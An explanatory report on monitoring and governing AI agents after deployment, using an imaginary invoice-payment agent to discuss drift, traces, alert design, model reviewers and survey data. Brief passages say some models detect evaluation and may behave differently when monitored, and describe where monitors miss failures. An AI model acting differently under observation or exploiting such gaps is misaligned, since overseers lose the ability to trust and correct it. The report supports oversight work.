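# Overseeing AI agents as a company scales them: monitoring, retraining, risk registers and added controls

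## Why does oversight have to continue after an AI agent is approved?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, search internal documents and process payments. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own work, whether it built or bought the agent. The vendor is the company that supplies the model or the finished agent. A careful deployer tests an agent before launch, weighs the risks and approves it for a particular use. That approval is a judgement about one version of the agent, working with certain systems, documents and people. Oversight has to continue after launch because all of these change, and the deployer needs to find out whether the judgement still holds and act when it does not.

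### What an agent consists of

An imaginary company's facilities department receives about 1,000 supplier invoices a month. It installs an agent that reads each invoice and compares it with the purchase order, the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price. If the two match and the total is under $5,000, the agent pays the invoice. Otherwise, it sends the invoice to a clerk. The agent has five parts, and different people control them.

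| Part | In the invoice agent | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that interprets the invoice and picks the next step | The vendor |
| Instructions | Written directions: match the order number, check the total, pass doubtful cases to a clerk | The deployer's own team |
| Memory | Stored notes from earlier tasks, such as "this supplier bills freight separately" | The agent's own use, day by day |
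| Tools | Connections to the mailbox, the purchase-order database and the payment system | Whoever runs those systems |
| Permissions | The right to read orders and to pay up to $5,000 | Finance and IT administrators |

When an invoice arrives, the surrounding software sends the model the instructions and the text of the invoice. The model produces a request to use a tool, for instance to look up an order number. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next request. This repeats until the agent has paid the invoice or passed it on. The trace is the step-by-step record of the task, with its inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results.

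A chatbot uses the same kind of model as an AI agent, but it produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. A chatbot that misreads an invoice gives a clerk a wrong summary, while an agent that makes the same mistake has already paid the supplier.

A conventional invoice script looks for the label "Total" and stops with an error if the supplier renames it "Amount due". An AI agent will probably read the new label correctly, which is why companies want agents for this work, but it can also misread a document and produce a plausible payment with no error message. The consultancy BCG says that regression testing, change management and service contracts all assume that identical inputs give identical outputs, but an agent can give different outputs on identical inputs, and both can be correct. BCG suggests restating guarantees as probabilities, such as 95% of runs within a set tolerance.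 By the same logic, one successful run on a test invoice shows only one of the agent's possible behaviours, and a deployer needs many runs to learn the range.

### From one department to many

Suppose the agent does well for six months, and the company extends it to marketing, human resources and two foreign subsidiaries. Even if its instructions haven't changed, the approval covered a different situation.

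In facilities, the two clerks who handled doubtful cases had known the suppliers for years. The new users lack that experience, and some have never worked with an agent. The documents also differ. Marketing pays freelancers who have no purchase order, human resources receives bills for staff medical checks, and the subsidiaries work with other currencies and tax rules. The agent needs access to four more ledgers, so a mistake or break-in can now affect more records. Volume rises from 1,000 invoices a month to 20,000. At an error rate of 0.5%, wrong payments rise from five a month to 100, and the rate could be higher on unfamiliar documents.

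Microsoft's *Scaling AI with purpose*, a vendor blog post, separates personal productivity agents from team-level and enterprise agents because an agent that summarises documents for one employee carries less risk than one that touches customer data across systems. At the companies it describes, moving an agent to a wider group of users generally triggers a new review. Access often spreads faster than these reviews. In a 2026 survey of 235 security chiefs and senior security leaders at large enterprises, reported by Dataconomy, 71% said AI tools could reach core business systems such as Salesforce and SAP, but only 16% said their organisations governed that access effectively. Cybersecurity Insiders ran the survey with Saviynt, which sells software for managing access rights.

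The number of agents grows as well as the reach of each one. BCG describes a typical large company in 2028 with 300 to 400 core processes, divided into as many as 1,300 subprocesses. If every subprocess used five to seven agents, the company would have between 6,500 and 9,100 agents. BCG counts more than 100,000 new technology assets once it includes the interfaces, data stores and tools that the agents use. This is a scenario from a firm that advises on such projects, and companies may not reach these numbers. Even a tenth as many agents would be too many for a committee to review one at a time, and reviewing each agent alone would still miss the failures that arise when one agent's output becomes another's input.

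### How an approval goes out of date

An approval can also lapse while the agent stays in one department and nobody there edits it.

The vendor may change the model after the agent is approved. Most deployers use the model over a network and have no copy of their own, so the vendor decides when to replace or retire a version. BCG puts the lifespan of tools and models at months, sometimes weeks. A newer model may be better on average but worse at handling one kind of document. For example, it might start to treat a pro forma invoice, which is only a quotation, as a demand for payment. *Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice*, an article by Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner for the audit firm Deloitte, lists vendor changes among the root causes to examine when results slip, along with prompt wording and faults in retrieving data. The guidance it discusses comes from COSO,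 a body whose internal-control framework many companies use for financial reporting. The article describes a general shift from assurance at a point in time to continuing checks on performance and risk.

An agent's inputs can change after approval for reasons unrelated to AI. A supplier redesigns its invoice and puts last month's unpaid balance above the new total. Another starts sending credit notes, which reduce what the company owes, in the same layout as its bills. The agent's tools can change too. After an upgrade, the purchase-order database might return prices that exclude tax instead of including it, and because the lookup still succeeds, it triggers no alert. Memory can change an agent's behaviour more slowly. BCG describes agents whose behaviour shifts as they accumulate memory and their context evolves, and argues that what some people see as "self-improvement" is better treated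 as drift, meaning a change over time in an agent's inputs, behaviour or results relative to the level at approval.

People also adapt to the agent, and this may be the hardest change to notice because no system logs it. In the first month, a clerk compares every invoice the agent passes on with the order. After six months of suggestions that were nearly always right, the same clerk may confirm each one in a few seconds. The clerk's review is still formally in place, but it catches fewer errors than it did when the company relied on it to approve the agent.

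Even if none of this happened, the tests before launch would have covered only part of real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give two main reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Tests mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real interactions, and the same input can produce a range of behaviour. They add that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may therefore act differently in use.

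The number of cases in an approval test also limits what it can show. Suppose the invoice agent handled all 500 invoices in its test correctly. At the usual 95% level of confidence, a test of *n* cases with no errors rules out only error rates above roughly 3/*n*, which here is 0.6%. The true rate could be lower, but 0.6% would mean six wrong outcomes a month at 1,000 invoices a month, and 120 at 20,000. The calculation also assumes that live invoices come from the same mix as the test set. Invoices from the freelancers and the foreign subsidiaries do not, so the test sets no upper limit on the error rate for them.

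### The oversight cycle

Work after approval is a cycle of five steps: observe, diagnose, update, reassess the risk, and adjust the controls. The tax change in the purchase-order database shows how they connect.

The finance team notices that the agent now sends 15% of invoices to clerks. The baseline, the performance measured at approval, was 8%. The team reads traces to find the cause and sees that invoices including tax no longer match orders excluding it. It then makes an update, meaning any change to an agent's model, instructions, data, memory, tools or permissions. Here, an engineer corrects the database connection and, before release, runs a fixed set of test invoices to check that nothing else has broken.

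After the fault is repaired, the traces also show that the clerks, with nearly twice their normal load, approved two duplicate invoices. So the team reassesses the risk. It raises the rating for duplicate payment in the risk register, the organisation's record of its risks with an owner, a rating, controls and a review date for each. Last, it adjusts the controls, the measures that prevent, detect or correct failures, by adding an automatic check for repeated invoice numbers to the payment system. The new check will produce its own alerts and mistakes, which the team will need to observe too.

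Diagnosis has to come before any update. A team that updated first might have rewritten the agent's instructions to tolerate price differences, which would have cleared the queue but let real overcharging through. Rao and colleagues similarly say that signals from real use should go back into safeguards, system design and the tests for the next release. They also found that people across the field agree monitoring is needed, but that its best practices, validated methods and even vocabulary are still immature. Companies are building these routines largely without a settled standard.

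### What the surveys of 2026 show

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,719 people, conducted from 4 May to 8 June. They came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Respondents were asked how far their organisation uses agents in each business function, with agents defined as systems built on foundation models that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Among respondents from the billion-dollar organisations, 40% said theirs was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the share stayed flat at 22%.

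About 29% of all respondents report scaling agents somewhere in their organisation. The shares for single functions are much lower: 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The shares for all eleven functions add up to 84 percentage points, so an organisation that has scaled agents has done so in about three functions on average. The imaginary company is at roughly this stage when its invoice agent moves beyond the facilities department.

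Agents also hold real authority in a fair number of organisations. In December EY (2026), the audit and consulting firm, released a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, conducted with Oxford Economics. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% let agents initiate financial transactions, as the invoice agent does. In the past year, 99% had had at least one agent problem or near miss that required someone to step in, though EY did not ask how serious these were. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports another survey, in which 95% of organisations do not let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review. This can be consistent with EY's 41%, because a decision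 can be material without being high-stakes, and an agent can approve something that a person reviews later.

Wording affects the governance figures in a similar way. Creatio's *The State of Enterprise AI Adoption* covers more than 600 IT and business decision-makers. Deloitte's figure comes from 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, according to *The Deloitte AI Report Every SMB Owner Needs to Read*. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* adds a stricter measure from a security perspective.

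| Survey | Sponsor | What respondents said they had | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatio | Creatio, which sells business software with AI agents | Fully established AI governance | 29% |
| Deloitte, in Steele and colleagues | Deloitte, which advises on AI governance | A mature governance model for autonomous agents | 21% |
| Cybersecurity Insiders | Netskope, which sells security software | Advanced maturity, with policy enforced in real time | 7% |
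| EY, in EconoTimes | EY, which advises on AI governance | Monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents | 6% |

The share falls as the questions move from having governance to putting it into practice. The surveys sampled different groups, so wording doesn't explain the whole spread, and every sponsor in the table sells something to companies that find their governance lacking. Still, a reader would be misled by seeing only that about a fifth have mature governance, or only that about one in sixteen can monitor and recover most of their agents.

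All of these are self-reports, which measure policy better than practice. Respondents can easily confirm that a policy exists, but it is harder for them to know whether staff follow it, particularly from the top of an organisation. In the McKinsey sample, 72% of the 1,490 respondents who answered as users of AI in their own work were executives or senior managers. An EY poll of 202 senior AI decision-makers at large US public companies shows the gap between policy and practice within one sample. EY (2026) published it in September as evidence that the use of autonomous AI outpaces its oversight. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. It also reports that 47% knew their organisation had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster, as does *AI leaders fear rapid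 tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026). Of the 91% who used agentic AI, 49% had not adapted their governance to it.

The 26% also casts doubt on the other answers. A company that cannot find its unauthorised agents does not know how many agents it has, so when it reports oversight of "most or all" of them, it can only mean those on its list. Some survey figures also combine plans with current practice. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either let some changes to live systems through on automated test results alone or were preparing to do so within a year. The figure had been 75% a month earlier. Working practice across an industry rarely changes by 19 points in a month, so the drop may reflect changes in respondents' plans or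 in the sample.

Questions about what a company has tried are more informative. In EY's December survey, 65% of leaders said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. In the Insurance Business survey, only one organisation in five had tested a response plan for AI failures.

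## What should be monitored, and what should happen when an alert fires?

Monitoring means measuring an agent repeatedly while it does real work, so that somebody notices when it fails and can stop it. An alert is a message that one of those measurements needs attention. The invoice agent now handles 20,000 invoices a month for five parts of the company. Nobody can watch all of that work, so the company has to choose what to measure and decide in advance who does what when a measurement looks wrong.

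### Six categories of monitoring

The NIST study by Rao and colleagues (AI 800-4) contains a broad list of things to monitor. Its three workshops, held in April and May 2025, drew more than 250 participants, including staff of federal agencies, model developers, deployers and outside evaluators. The team sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from the 87 papers into six categories and attached a question to each. The right-hand column below applies the questions to the invoice agent.

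| Category | Question | A measure for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of payments found wrong when a clerk rechecks 200 random ones each month |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Share of purchase-order lookups that fail or take more than ten seconds |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? | Share of the agent's suggestions that clerks change, and the time they spend on each |
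| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Number of invoices that name a different bank account from the supplier's record |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Number of payments of $5,000 or more without a clerk's recorded approval, which should be zero |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | How much longer small suppliers wait for their money than large ones |

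The last category can apply even to an invoice agent. Marketing's freelancers have no purchase orders, so the agent sends all their invoices to clerks. The freelancers may then wait longest to be paid, although they can least afford a delay.

Functionality is the hardest to measure because it requires ground truth, the correct answer or outcome against which an agent's work can be judged. Rao and colleagues found that ground truth is often late, expensive or missing once a system is in use. For the invoice agent, some of it comes from suppliers, who usually complain when they are underpaid but may keep quiet when they are overpaid. Counting only complaints will therefore miss most overpayments, so a clerk has to recheck a random sample. At an error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 200 contains only one error on average, so telling a real decline in performance from chance takes statistical tests.

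Human factors came up more in the NIST study's workshops than in the papers it reviewed, and security came up less. Rao and colleagues suggest that human-factors monitoring may be relatively underexplored. Workshop participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. For example, a company might track lookup speed because its software reports it automatically, but neglect overpayments because somebody has to look for them.

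Across the categories, participants lacked a settled standard and were often unsure what to measure. Some said organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost, and long agent tasks are especially expensive to check. Logs are also often fragmented. The invoice agent leaves records in the mailbox, the vendor's model service, the purchase-order database and the payment system, so an engineer reconstructing one payment may have to join four sets of records with different formats and clocks.

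The right monitoring frequency is also unsettled. One participant asked whether "continuous" monitoring means continuous, and the study doesn't answer the question. Until there is a standard, a company can reasonably base the frequency on how much damage a delay would do. It could check bank details before sending each payment, look at failed lookups every day and recheck the random sample every month. A change of model or the addition of a new department should trigger an unscheduled check.

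### What a trace records

Most of these measures come from traces. If a plumbing firm sends an invoice for $4,200, the trace starts with the text of the invoice, the agent's version and the name of the model. It then shows the model's request to look up the purchase order, the price the database returned and how long the lookup took. After that, it shows the model's request to pay, with the amount and the bank account, and the payment system's confirmation. The trace may also include the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that vendors usually use to measure and charge for a model's work.

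OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has draft rules for agent traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the type of operation and the model's provider, and calls for the agent's version and the model's name where these are available. Separate fields record the model that the agent requested and the model that responded. This can help detect when a vendor changes the model after approval, a problem raised in the previous section. If the vendor reports exact versions, the second field shows the day a new version first responded.

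Under the draft, the agent's instructions and the text of its messages are recorded only if the deployer turns this on. Leaving it off saves storage and protects privacy, but an engineer might then see that a task finished without an error and not what the invoice said. That can make a misread invoice impossible to diagnose.

Even a long trace can lack the evidence an investigator needs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026, found that logging tools generally record individual model and tool calls well, but less consistently record the links between agents, the reasons for an action and the permissions in force at the time. If a payment from last month is disputed and an administrator changed the agent's limit last week, today's settings won't show whether the agent was allowed to make the payment.

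Some tools fill in missing reasons by having a model infer them from the agent's inputs and outputs. Investigators should label these reasons as guesses made afterwards. They should also be cautious about reasoning that the agent's own model wrote during the task. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that this reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

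Where the recording takes place also matters. Wang and colleagues found that most tools record from inside the agent's own software, some at the boundary with other systems, and only a few do both. A company should want both for payments, because the agent's software shows which payment the model requested and the payment system shows what money moved. If the two disagree, either the trace is wrong or someone else is using the agent's account.

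Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, give a broader reason to monitor the whole application. They argue that attacks on a language model, like an agent's own mistakes, often cause failures with no clear signature, and that deployers should expect such failures in normal operation and keep the records needed to investigate them.

### Three ways to search traces

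Fixed thresholds are the simplest method. The company writes a rule, such as "send an alert if the agent looks up the same order more than five times". IMDA's examples are an attempt at unauthorised access and too many repeated tool calls within a set period. Rules like these need little computing power, run fast enough to check a payment before it is sent, and produce alerts that anyone can understand. But they catch only the failures that somebody thought of. If the agent mistakes a pro forma invoice for a demand for payment, the order number and the amount may both be correct, and no rule about either will catch the mistake. Thresholds also go out of date. A limit of five lookups may suit the facilities department but cause constant false alarms once the foreign subsidiaries join, because their invoices need extra lookups for exchange rates.

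Anomaly detection compares each trace with earlier ones and flags it if it differs, for example in step order, timing or the data used. This can find problems that nobody predicted. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that checks whether a trace follows an agent's normal work patterns. On the project's own test set, the detector did better than general-purpose language models asked to spot the anomalies directly. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller with current ones.

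Anomaly detection can flag correct work because it is unusual and miss mistakes that are common. Marketing's first hundred freelancer invoices would all look abnormal, even if they were correct. A mistake that the agent has made since its first day would look normal, because the detector was trained on data that includes it.

A model reviewer is a second language model that reads a trace and answers questions about it, such as whether the document was a request for payment and whether the agent passed a doubtful case to a clerk, as its instructions require. Because it interprets text, it may catch the words "pro forma" where a numerical rule would not. It costs more per trace than such a rule, and it makes mistakes. If it uses the same model as the agent, it may misread the same documents. It also reads the same supplier text, so a misleading invoice could mislead both.

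Many published detection methods produce results too late to stop a payment. Wang and colleagues compared nine studies on detecting abnormal or unsafe runs, several of which use model reviewers. Only four had methods that could produce a result while the agent was still working. Six of the nine flagged the run as a whole without identifying a step, so a person has to search the trace for the fault. For the invoice agent, it makes sense to run simple rules before every payment and the slower methods afterwards, when they can still reveal a pattern.

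Any of these methods can miss problems for reasons unrelated to its design. Rao and colleagues note that some AI systems seem to behave differently when monitored, and researchers have found gaps in monitoring coverage even at leading AI laboratories.

### How well model reviewers agree with people

A simple percentage can make a reviewer look much better than it is. Suppose 95% of traces are fine. A reviewer that approves every trace agrees with people 95% of the time and finds nothing. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

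κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The reviewer that approves everything scores 0.

Model reviewers do best with narrow, explicit questions. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, had a model reviewer and human annotators judge whether the agent met specific written criteria in 100 traces. They agreed on 95.7% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its reviewer grading notes and reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. Those kappas are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted every case the human annotators found ambiguous as agreement.

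Agreement varies more when the questions call for judgement. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three people and a set of model reviewers graded 117 traces on several aspects of the agent's work. On the development set, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.86 across aspects. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gave a model the harder task of labelling each step by type of behaviour. Kappa was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The check used only one human annotator and 56 steps, but it suggests that a company should be wary of dashboards that report counts of an agent's "planning errors".

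People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely a model reviewer can be expected to match them. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether phone agents had succeeded in 931 tasks, with two to four students judging each one. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.77 because about half the tasks were successes. A model reviewer that reaches this level agrees with a person about as well as another person would.

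A bigger model doesn't necessarily make a better reviewer. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared a model reviewer with four people who graded 128 traces, and found 148 criteria on which the model disagreed with them. The model was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69, so it had no strong bias. In tests of five other models, the larger ones did not agree better with people, and GPT-5.4 consistently rejected too much work. A company that changes its reviewer may therefore see its alerts rise or fall even though its agents' behavior hasn't changed.

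These tests all used benchmark tasks, not supplier payments, so a deployer needs to check its own reviewer. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) provides a good model. Three experts each labelled 100 traces without seeing the reviewer's verdicts, using exactly the information the reviewer had. The invoice team could copy this method, but it should add several dozen traces of known failures, including old incidents and mistakes made on purpose in a test system. If 0.5% of payments contain errors, a random sample of 100 would probably contain none, and the team would not learn whether the reviewer catches errors.

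### What to log and how to respond

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It advises companies to decide first whether they want logs for stopping failures as they happen, debugging them afterwards or helping to connect different components, and then to choose what to log. It gives priority to high-risk activities, such as changes to database records and financial transactions. The invoice company could keep full traces of every payment and only short records of routine lookups.

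IMDA recommends watching several layers, including the exchange between user and agent, the agent's use of tools and the model's reasoning, because this helps locate the source of a failure. If the purchase-order database returns the wrong price, the fault will show in the tool layer even though the model reasoned correctly. Version 1.5 added this advice to the January version, along with recommendations to connect agent monitoring to a company's existing monitoring platforms, feed the findings back into tests and prevent anyone from deleting records of failures.

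A company can set up monitoring before it extends an agent to more people. IMDA describes how GovTech, Singapore's agency for digital government, first limited its coding agents to its own employees and to lower-risk systems. During that phase, GovTech began setting up central logging and monitoring to prepare for use by developers in other agencies.

The framework lists the same three sources of alerts: thresholds, anomaly detection and agents that monitor other agents. It then asks companies to match each type of alert to a level of intervention. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review. Higher-priority ones may justify a temporary halt until a person has looked at the case. For a catastrophic malfunction or a compromised agent, IMDA suggests termination and a fallback. It leaves the actual thresholds to the deployer. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

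| Alert | Response | Who acts, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needed more than ten lookups for one invoice | The trace joins a list for review | An engineer, within a week |
| The bank account differs from the supplier's record | The payment waits, and other invoices continue | A clerk phones the supplier the same day |
| The agent tries to open a ledger that it has no right to read | The agent takes no new invoices until someone has read the trace | The engineer on duty, within an hour |
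| Several payments have gone to accounts that nobody recognises | IT removes the agent's access to the payment system, and clerks process invoices by hand | The head of finance and the security team, at once |

The response to an alert should depend on how reliable the alert is and how serious the harm could be. At 20,000 invoices a month, the agent handles roughly 110 an hour during a normal working day. If an alert pauses the agent and is usually false, it would delay hundreds of payments unnecessarily, and staff would soon look for a way to switch the alert off. An alert that holds a single payment can be wrong more often, because checking it takes one phone call.

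A weekly review can catch a wrong ledger note in time to correct it, but money that left on Monday is hard to recover. Alerts about actions that are hard to reverse therefore have to fire before the action and be tied to approval checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person's consent. IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when the people who should approve it are unreachable. If an alert about a bank account fires on a Saturday and no clerk is at work, the payment stays on hold until Monday, even if the company may owe a late fee.

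One workshop participant in the NIST study said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. The last column of the table is meant to prevent this. Whoever handles an alert should also record whether it was false, because the company needs to know how many alerts were false to adjust a threshold sensibly.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the company grows to 200 agents, each taking 500 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, and the monitor sounds good. Its daily results are as follows:

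- The agents take 200 × 500 = 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful.
- The monitor catches 9 of the 10.
- It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless actions, which is about 1,000.
- Staff receive about 1,009 alerts. At two minutes each, these take about 34 hours to review.

The company would need more than four people reviewing alerts full time, eight hours a day. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. People who see about 111 false alarms for every real one are likely to start dismissing alerts quickly. IMDA warns about this alert fatigue, which would lower the true catch rate below 90%.

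The number of daily alerts depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Cutting that rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the total from 1,009 to 109, while catching all ten harmful actions would add only one alert a day. For the same reason, agreement figures for model reviewers need careful interpretation. A reviewer can agree with people more than 95% of the time and still wrongly flag 2% of harmless actions, which here would mean about 2,000 false alarms a day.

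Risk-based sampling reduces the number of actions that the monitor checks. Suppose 10,000 of the daily actions move money or change records, and 9 of the 10 harmful actions are among them. The company checks all 10,000 and a random 2% of the other 90,000, which are mostly lookups. It gets about 126 alerts, which take just over four hours to review, and catches about 8 harmful actions, compared with 9 when it checks every action.

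The random 2% tests the company's assumption about where the harm lies, so it is useful even though it will almost never contain a harmful action. If 5 of the 10 harmful actions were among the lookups, the sample would reveal one about every eleven days, and without it the company might never discover the problem.

With a second-stage check, the first monitor still covers everything, but a slower, more careful check examines each alert before it reaches a person. This could be a model that reads the full trace or a program that compares the payment with the supplier's record. If it passes on 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, staff receive about 58 alerts a day, of which roughly one in seven is real.

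| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | Alerts for people to read each day | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor every action | 9.0 | 1,009 | 34 |
| Risk-based sampling | 8.1 | 126 | 4.2 |
| Second check on every alert | 8.1 | 58 | 1.9 |
| Sampling and second check | 7.3 | 13 | 0.4 |

The combined arrangement saves more than 33 hours a day but misses nearly three harmful actions instead of one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. The company can probably recover three duplicate payments of $200, but three leaks of payroll data would be much worse. The company can also use some of the saved time to investigate each alert more thoroughly, since 13 alerts at 20 minutes each would still take less than four and a half hours. It should record the failures that still get through in its risk register as part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once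 the controls are in place.

The second check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two models that review the same trace may both wrongly flag the same unusual invoice. If the second check removed only half of the false alarms, people would still have to review about 508 alerts a day, which would take about 17 hours. A check that uses different evidence, such as the supplier's bank record, is more likely to help than a second review of the same trace.

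### Privacy and the monitoring of staff

Detailed traces can expose private information about people who have nothing to do with a failure. The human resources department receives bills for staff medical checks, so a full trace of the agent processing one may contain an employee's name, the clinic and the type of examination. Perhaps two people in human resources saw such a bill before the company introduced the agent, but now every engineer who can read the traces can see it.

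Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy. The NIST review notes that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help someone identify a user, and that privacy trades off against the level of detail. The invoice company could keep the amounts, order numbers and tool results for every payment, store the document text separately for a shorter time, and let engineers open that text only to investigate an incident. Separate storage also eases the conflict between IMDA's advice to make records of failures impossible to delete and the privacy principle of keeping personal data no longer than necessary.

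A company can also keep sensitive data away from the agent. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. A secure part of the system holds the salaries, identity numbers and bank details and does the calculations. The agent receives only reference codes and general reasons for any problem, so its input contains no salaries that could leak into a trace. Terminal 3 still keeps a tamper-proof record of each step, including blocked actions.

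France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, has published a note on agentic AI. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* places it in a rapidly growing body of commentary from such regulators, including those in Britain and Spain. Legal duties to keep and protect logs differ between countries.

Monitoring should also cover the clerks who check the agent. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. If they rarely intervene or review very quickly, they may be approving everything without looking. The clerks in the invoice example came to confirm in seconds what they had once compared line by line. IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find "outlier" humans, whose decisions differ strongly from the norm.

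These numbers are easy to misread. A clerk who changes very little may be careless, or the agent may be doing well. A clerk who is slower than the others may get the difficult foreign invoices. The measures can also change the behaviour they are supposed to track. Workshop participants in the NIST study raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people are pressured to meet it. Clerks who know a low rejection rate looks bad can reject a few correct invoices each day and wait a minute before approving the rest.

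A more direct test than speed or rejection rates is to add a few invoices with known errors to the clerks' queue, with the payments blocked, and count how many they catch. This is still surveillance, and in a team of two clerks even a team average reveals a lot about each person. The company should tell the clerks that it runs such tests, explain who sees the results, and use the results to fix the review process, for example by giving clerks fewer cases or clearer information. If it uses them to rank or discipline staff, the clerks will have good reason to hide mistakes, and the company will lose one of its best sources of information about the agent.

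## How can a company tell that an agent has become worse?

An agent can become worse without producing error messages, and its results also vary by chance from week to week. Suppose clerks recheck a random sample of the invoice agent's work and find that it handled 95% of invoices correctly in spring and 92% in autumn. They count an invoice as correct only if the payment, the entry in the books and the decision whether to involve a clerk were all right, which is stricter than checking the payment alone. The company needs to know whether the fall is due to chance and, if not, what caused it, because new instructions will not repair a faulty database.

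### Seven sources of decline

| What changes | Example | Signal that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Freelancers' invoices, which the agent finds hard, grow from 5% to 20% of the total | Accuracy on each type of invoice stays the same, and only the mix changes |
| The right answer | Finance decides that all freight charges need a clerk's approval, and nobody updates the agent | Errors start on the date of the new rule, on invoices just like those the agent used to get right |
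| The vendor's model | A new version reads the German amount 1.250,00 as 1.25 | Old invoices give new results even with the old tool results and the old memory |
| A tool | The purchase-order database starts to return prices without tax | An engineer who sends the same lookup without the agent also gets a new answer |
| Reference data | The table of exchange rates stopped updating in March | Errors affect only foreign invoices and grow with the age of the table |
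| Memory | The agent keeps a note that a supplier bills freight separately, which is no longer true | The error disappears when an engineer runs the invoice with an empty memory |
| People's behaviour | Managers ask suppliers to split large bills so that each part stays under the $5,000 limit | Many totals fall just below $5,000, mostly in a few departments |

A change in the mix of inputs can lower an agent's overall accuracy even if the agent handles each type of input as well as before. Suppose it handles 97% of ordinary invoices correctly and 85% of freelancers' invoices. When freelancers send 5% of the invoices, overall accuracy is 96.4%, and when they send 20%, it is 94.6%. A company that looked only at overall accuracy might spend weeks searching for a fault in the model.

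Replaying old invoices is often the quickest way to narrow down the cause. An engineer reruns 100 invoices from the spring in a test system, using the tool results stored in their traces and the agent's memory as it was then. If the agent does clearly worse than it did in spring and nobody has edited its instructions, the vendor has probably changed the model or the way it runs. If the agent does as well as before, the engineer connects today's tools and reference data, then adds today's memory, to see when errors appear. If they never appear, the cause is probably new kinds of invoices, new rules or changes in people's behaviour. The engineer runs each invoice several times at every step because the agent's results vary.

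Without such a comparison, a team can easily blame the wrong part. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, notes that people often attribute outside tools' failures to the model's reasoning. The deployer's own cost-cutting measures, such as shortening inputs, switching to weaker models and heavily reusing stored answers, can also reduce accuracy without triggering an alert. Vinay writes that users tend to notice the decline long before monitoring detects it.

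### Tools that change without notice

A changed tool is hard to spot because the model never sees the tool's code. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a server supplies each tool's name, plain-language description and input format. The model chooses and uses tools based on this text. In *REGAL*, Agrawal (2026) calls it "tool drift" when the definition the model sees and the software behind it change separately until they no longer match.

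Such mismatches are common. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with their code and found that 9.93% did not match. Some of these descriptions were probably wrong from the start, so the figure does not measure drift alone. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the version histories of 515 servers and found that by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. They then made similar changes to a set of test servers and had agents repeat the same tasks. Performance fell by 13.7% with GPT-5.4 and 14.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which now have successors.

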